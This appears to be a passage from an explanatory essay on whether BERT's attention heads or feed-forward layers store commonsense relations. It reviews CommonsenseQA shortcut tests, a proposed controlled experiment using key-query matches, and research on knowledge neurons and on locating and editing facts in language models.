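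Cui and colleagues report that 15.78% of the pairs of answer and question concept in the test questions also occur in the training questions. BERT could have memorised these links during fine-tuning, so the comparison should use the other 84%.

### Shortcuts in the questions

If the right answers in CommonsenseQA had a telltale feature, such as being longer or more specific, a model could find them without linking them to the questions. Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Shortcutted Commonsense* by retraining models on parts of the input. RoBERTa-Large scored 73.8% with questions and answers but only 21.8% with answers alone, which is within two standard errors of the 20% expected by chance. With questions alone, it scored 19.6%, since it had nothing to distinguish the candidate answers and could only guess.

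Other datasets were much easier to solve from the answers alone. On PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, RoBERTa-Large scored 79.5% with the full input and 73.5% when it saw only the two proposed solutions and not the goal. CommonsenseQA also held up better when Branco and colleagues replaced words with near-synonyms to mislead the model. Accuracy fell by 27% of its original value, compared with 43% to 64% on the three other datasets they tested. RoBERTa-Large is stronger than BERT-base and should be better at finding shortcuts, so BERT-base is unlikely to succeed on CommonsenseQA through the answers alone.

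This result supports the dataset and, indirectly, Cui and colleagues, because a model that scores well must be relating the answer to the question somehow. But it doesn't show which words of the question matter. A more specific test would replace only the question concept, "river", with the mask token and retrain the model. If accuracy fell from 58.6% to near 20%, the question concept would be essential. If it stayed above 50%, most of BERT's success would come from words like "cup" and "sunny", and a link to "river" could not explain much of it.

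### A protocol for commonsense links

These controls can be combined in one experiment that uses sets of four short sequences. One set could use two related pairs, "river" and "waterfall", and "desk" and "drawer". Each sequence asks either "What might you see near the river?" or "What might you see near the desk?", followed by either "waterfall" or "drawer". Two of the four sequences contain a related pair, and the other two swap the answers. The words should have equal numbers of tokens so that all positions stay the same.

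For each head, let $s$ be the match between the answer's query and the question concept's key before the softmax, which avoids the effect of other tokens on the attention weight. The measure is the average match for related pairs minus the average for swapped pairs:

$$D = \frac{(s_{\text{waterfall, river}} + s_{\text{drawer, desk}}) - (s_{\text{drawer, river}} + s_{\text{waterfall, desk}})}{2}$$

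Here are two heads with invented values.

| Link | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| waterfall to river | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| drawer to desk | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| drawer to river | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| waterfall to desk | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| $D$ | 0 | 0.4 |

Head A matches "river" more strongly than "desk" by 1.3, whichever answer follows. It might do very well on the most associated word test, but its $D$ is zero because every word appears once in a related pair and once in a swapped pair. Preferences for nouns, rare words or certain positions cancel out in the same way. Head B also matches a word more strongly with its related partner.

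Ordinary association does not cancel out, since "waterfall" and "river" often appear together in text. The experiment therefore needs a second group of sets, whose pairs have the same PMI as the related pairs but no commonsense relation. "River" and "population" might be such a pair, because both appear in articles about towns. People should judge whether the pairs are related, because ConceptNet leaves out some real relations.

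Suppose there are 1,000 sets of each kind. Half serve to choose the head with the highest $D$ for related pairs, and the other half, with different concepts, serve to test it. If $D$ has a standard deviation of 1.5 across sets, its standard error on 500 sets is 0.07, and the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

$$1.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{500}} \approx 0.095$$

The researcher would repeat the measurement, choosing the head again each time, on several BERTs with random weights and on others in which only the word vectors are trained. The researcher would then do ten fine-tuning runs on CommonsenseQA and ten on each of the two control tasks. Finally, blocking the chosen head's link would show whether BERT uses that link.

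| Comparison | Result expected if the head tracks the relation | Result against this |
|---|---|---|
| Related and swapped pairs | $D$ clearly above 0 | $D$ near 0 |
| Related and merely associated pairs | Higher $D$ for related pairs | Equal $D$ |
| Trained and untrained BERT | Higher $D$ after training | Equal $D$ |
| CommonsenseQA and control fine-tuning | Larger rise after CommonsenseQA | Equal rise |

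It is best to write down the predictions and the smallest difference that would matter beforehand. Alam did this, and two of the four predictions failed. An observed difference of zero between related and merely associated pairs would have a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.19. If the smallest difference that matters is 0.2, that result would count against the hypothesis that the head represents a commonsense relation. This holds even if $D$ were well above zero for both groups, because association alone would explain the head's preference.

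An equal rise after control fine-tuning would refute only the claim that CommonsenseQA strengthens the links. The original BERT might still have them. Even failure on every row would not show that BERT lacks the knowledge. For example, BERT-large handled negation very well, although its heads gained no more from training on negation than from memorising random labels.

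## Whether heads store knowledge or move it

A head computes new attention weights for each input and keeps none of them, so it can store a relation, such as the one between "countryside" and "bird", only in its parameters. Researchers looking for facts in language models' parameters first found them mainly in the feed-forward networks, and later in some heads as well. Most of this work concerns named entities and models that generate text, so it is only indirect evidence about common sense in BERT.

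### The two products inside a head

Each head uses four matrices. The query and key matrices only ever act together, as do the value matrix and the head's part of the output matrix, so they combine into two products:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}, \qquad W_{VO} = W_V W_O$$

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, describe $W_{QK}$ as the part of the head that reads and $W_{VO}$ as the part that writes. For "countryside" attending to "bird", with vectors $x_c$ and $x_b$, the match before the softmax is $x_c W_{QK}\, x_b^{\top} / 8$. What "countryside" receives, before weighting, is $x_b W_{VO}$. (Both formulas leave out small constant terms.)

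If $W_{QK}$ stored the triple (bird, AtLocation, countryside), the match between "bird" and "countryside" would be high even when computed from their original word vectors. But a match is a single number, so it doesn't identify the relation between the words. To store AtLocation, the head would also have to match other pairs linked by location, such as "fish" and "sea", but not pairs linked in other ways, such as "bird" and "wing".

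If $W_{VO}$ stored the triple, it would turn the vector for "bird" into one that points towards "countryside". Any token that attended to "bird" would then have some of that vector added to its own, even if "countryside" never appeared in the text.

A head can have either property without the other. One head might match the two words but pass on only the fact that a bird was mentioned. Another might always attend to the previous word and, when that word is "bird", turn it into "countryside". Cui and colleagues' tests would miss the second head because they measure only attention weights.

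A high attention weight does not even show that the association is in $W_{QK}$. In this invented example, vectors have two entries, one for birds and one for the countryside, so "bird" starts as (1, 0) and "countryside" as (0, 1). Head A matches similar vectors, while head B's parameters link the two words.

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| $W_{QK}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$ |
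| Match with the original "bird", (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Match after an earlier layer changes "bird" to (1, 0.8) | 0.8 | 1 |

After the change, both heads show a strong link. In head A, the association came from the earlier layer, and the head would respond the same way to any two similar vectors.

This could explain heads 9-0 and 8-7, which have many layers before them, but not the first-layer head that did almost as well, since no feed-forward network has run by then. Any association this head uses must be in its own matrices or in BERT's word vectors, which may already be similar for related words.

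### Feed-forward networks as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that a feed-forward network works like a table of stored patterns. Leaving out a constant term, its output for a token with vector $x$ is

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $f$ turns negative numbers into zero. The better $x$ matches a key $k_i$, the more of the value $v_i$ the network adds to the token's vector. (These keys and values are not the ones in attention.) A network could hold the bird fact as a key that matches birds and a value that points towards the countryside. BERT-base has 3,072 such pairs in each layer.

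Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined a 16-layer model that predicts the next word, not BERT. They chose 160 keys at random, and graduate students read the 25 text openings that matched each key best. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In lower layers the openings often shared only their last word, while in upper layers they tended to share a topic, such as television shows. One key matched statements that one thing was part of another.

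The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word was the word that followed its key's best-matching text in up to 3.5% of pairs. This is far above chance (0.0004%), but most pairs do not simply connect a pattern with its next word. In at least 68% of cases, a layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single value, so a layer's output usually depends on many pairs together. Even so, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that these pairs compare well with the features that researchers extract using separate tools.

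In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for facts in BERT-base. They used 27,738 facts, such as the capital of Ireland, and phrased each in about nine ways with the answer masked. A neuron here is one key-value pair, and its activation is how strongly the input matches the key. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the right answer, and kept the neurons that contributed strongly across most phrasings. This left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers.

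Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for their high activation changed the probability by less than 2%. Dai and colleagues then tried to replace facts by altering the value vectors of about four neurons. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, but never when they altered random neurons.

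A few neurons in BERT clearly affect whether it produces a fact. The figure of four neurons per fact is less informative than it seems, because Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average for each relation was between two and five. The right answer also kept most of its probability when they switched these neurons off. They searched only the feed-forward networks, so their results don't show whether heads store facts too.

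In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar in BERT. They found one neuron that contributed to both "this" and "that", and another to both "these" and "those". In their view, feed-forward networks store patterns of word use, not knowledge. They argue that a model that has stored the fact that a dentist treats a toothache should also predict that a dentist treats tooth pain, and they found that methods for editing facts do poorly on such synonyms. Whether a pattern of word use counts as knowledge is partly a matter of definition, but if BERT linked "bird" to "countryside" and not to "rural area", the link would be hard to call common sense.

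### Editing a fact and finding where it was

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied larger generative models, mainly GPT-2 XL. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". They ran such a prompt once and saved every internal vector. Then they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually made the model stop predicting the right word. They repeated the noisy run while restoring some of the saved values, and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

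Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. At the last token of the subject, restoring the output of middle-layer feed-forward networks recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention output recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues inferred that the feed-forward networks recall facts about the subject and that heads then copy the information to where the model makes its prediction.

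To test this, they inserted false facts by changing one matrix $W$ in one feed-forward network:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $k_*$ is the vector that the subject produces inside the network, and $v_*$ is an output that makes the model predict "Paris". The formula ensures that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. It uses the matrix $C$, which describes the vectors that ordinary text produces, to disturb other facts as little as possible.

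In a test on 7,500 false facts, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Editing with Dai and colleagues' neurons worked poorly in this model. The new answer was more probable in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% with no edit.

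Even an edit that works this well may not show that the fact was in the edited layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J by comparing how much restoring a layer brought back the answer with how well an edit to that layer worked. The correlation was −0.13 in the sixth layer and near zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the restoration results raised this only to 94.8%.

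Part of the reason may be that edits nearly always worked, which left little variation to explain. In every layer tested except the last, they achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success. Editing a layer can evidently override a fact even when that layer had little to do with recalling it, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

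### Heads that extract facts

Later work suggested that heads do more than copy. Geva, Bastings and colleagues, whose knockout experiments blocked attention to the subject, also examined which parts of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J supply the answer. In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 words that scored highest for the subject's vector were related to the subject, such as "Marvel" and "armor" for "Iron Man". In GPT-2 XL, switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward networks cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention in the same layers cut it by less than 30%.

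The model then has to select one of these attributes. In 68.2% of queries, the combined output of the heads in at least one layer favoured the final answer above every other word. The feed-forward networks did this in 31.3% of queries. The answer's average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000, so the heads were not just copying a word that already stood out.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues tested whether the heads' parameters held the facts by applying each head's $W_{VO}$ to the word vectors of the subject. At least one head ranked the answer among its top ten words in 30.2% of the cases where attention supplied the answer in GPT-2 XL, and in 39.3% of such cases in GPT-J. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads per layer and about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. If the search covered only the layer that supplied the answer, as the description suggests, random rankings would succeed about 0.5% of the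 time for each subject token. If it covered all 1,200 heads, random rankings would succeed about 21% of the time, and the result would be much less impressive.

Elhelo and Geva turned this idea into a general test. They multiply $W_{VO}$ by the model's vectors for all tokens, as inputs ($E$) and as outputs ($U$):

$$M = E\, W_{VO}\, U$$

The row of $M$ for "France" shows how strongly the head promotes every other token when it attends to "France". A head's score for a relation is the share of known pairs, such as France and Paris, in which the second word ranks near the top of the first word's row, with the cutoff usually set at the top ten. The score uses no text or attention weights, so it measures only what is in the parameters.

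They tested 20 relations in six generative models. They checked the scores by comparing them with the heads' outputs on short prompts, and then by removing the highest-scoring heads. The table shows the relations closest to common sense, with capital cities for comparison.

| Relation | Correlation between score and head output, Llama-3.1 8B | Accuracy of Pythia 12B | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads |
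|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Object to superclass | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Work to location | 0.44 | – | – | – |

Removing the heads for superclasses (what kind of thing an object is) halved accuracy on that relation, but lowered it only from 0.90 to 0.87 on control relations. This is good evidence that heads in generative models can store relations between ordinary words. But many heads held the same relation to different degrees, and Elhelo and Geva counted a head as implementing a relation if it covered just 15% of the pairs. The work-to-location relation, the closest to AtLocation, had the weakest correlation of any relation.

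They analysed only $W_{VO}$, whereas Cui and colleagues' link weights depend on $W_{QK}$, so the best evidence that heads store relations concerns a part of the head that link weights do not measure. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) shows why this matters. For prompts of the form "[person] plays the sport of", it identifies heads that attend strongly to the person and extract facts about them, including facts other than their sport. A similar head in BERT could give "bird" a high weight whether the question was about where birds live or what they eat.

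Recent studies suggest that the role of attention in recalling facts varies with the model and the relation. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward networks to recall at the subject's last token, the reverse of what Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the range of answers a relation allows predicts how concentrated the relation's features are in individual heads. Results for capitals may therefore not carry over to AtLocation, which allows almost any place as an answer, whereas a country has one capital.

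Elhelo and Geva's random heads could come from any layer, while the relation heads were mostly in the middle and upper layers. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) uses a stricter design, choosing relation heads on four fifths of the data and testing them on the rest. It compares the effect of removing these heads with the effect of removing random heads that are in the same layers and have outputs of about the same size, so neither layer nor output size can explain a difference. The same design would suit a test of BERT's supposed AtLocation heads.

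### Locating common sense

Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, tested whether GPT-2 Large and XL could judge statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" as true or false. Without further training, GPT-2 XL judged about 51% of the statements in one dataset correctly, and tracing of the kind Meng and colleagues used showed no clear pattern. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 77%, and tracing pointed to early feed-forward networks. The comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning created the pattern or only made existing knowledge usable for the task. The same doubt applies to any relation found only in a fine-tuned BERT.

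They then edited the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to correct its mistakes. Edits at the verb corrected 87.9% of its mistakes on one set of statements. Accuracy on paraphrases rose only from 33.6% to 37.4%. Accuracy stayed at 31.1% on statements that explain the judgement, such as that trees have no legs, which explains why "Trees kick balls" is false. The edits also changed about 40% of the model's judgements on related statements, which should have stayed the same. The edits mostly changed the model's response to particular sentences, which is consistent with Niu and colleagues' criticism.

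*Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) studies knowledge of everyday events, such as what someone about to get married wants to do next. Restoring vectors after adding noise suggested that this knowledge, unlike facts about entities, is scattered over feed-forward networks and most attention layers. But the answers averaged 16 tokens, and producing a whole phrase may involve more parts of the model than producing a one-word answer such as "Apple" or "Seattle". A fair comparison would use answers of equal length.

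Editing methods give no clearer evidence that models store common sense in a special place. *CommonsenseVIS* (2023) trains its editor on CommonsenseQA questions and changes only a model's last two layers, far from the early layers that Gupta and colleagues edited. *CaseEdit* (2025) found that a general method for editing facts did about as well on common sense as Gupta and colleagues' specialised method. If Hase and colleagues' argument is right, neither choice of method is strong evidence of where a model stored the knowledge.

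Facts about named entities are only a partial guide to commonsense knowledge. "The Space Needle" is a rare phrase tied to one city, while "bird" is a common word with many possible locations. Meng and colleagues note that they did not investigate spatial knowledge, which many CommonsenseQA questions require. The tasks also differ, because a model completing "The Space Needle is in downtown" must produce the answer, while BERT already has "countryside" in its input and only has to judge how well it fits. A match in $W_{QK}$ might be enough for that, even if no part of the network could produce "countryside" from "bird". Gupta and colleagues' true-or-false task is closer to what BERT does, though they too used generative models.

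Researchers could test BERT's own parameters in the same way. For AtLocation pairs whose words are both single tokens, they could check how high "bird" ranks for "countryside" in each head's $W_{QK}$, and how high "countryside" ranks for "bird" in its $W_{VO}$. The $W_{QK}$ test would be most reliable in the first layer, where no earlier layer has changed the word vectors. The controls for word class and co-occurrence would still be necessary. If a later head such as 8-7 had high link weights but ranked these pairs no higher than unrelated ones in either matrix, the association would more likely come from the vectors it receives than from the head itself.
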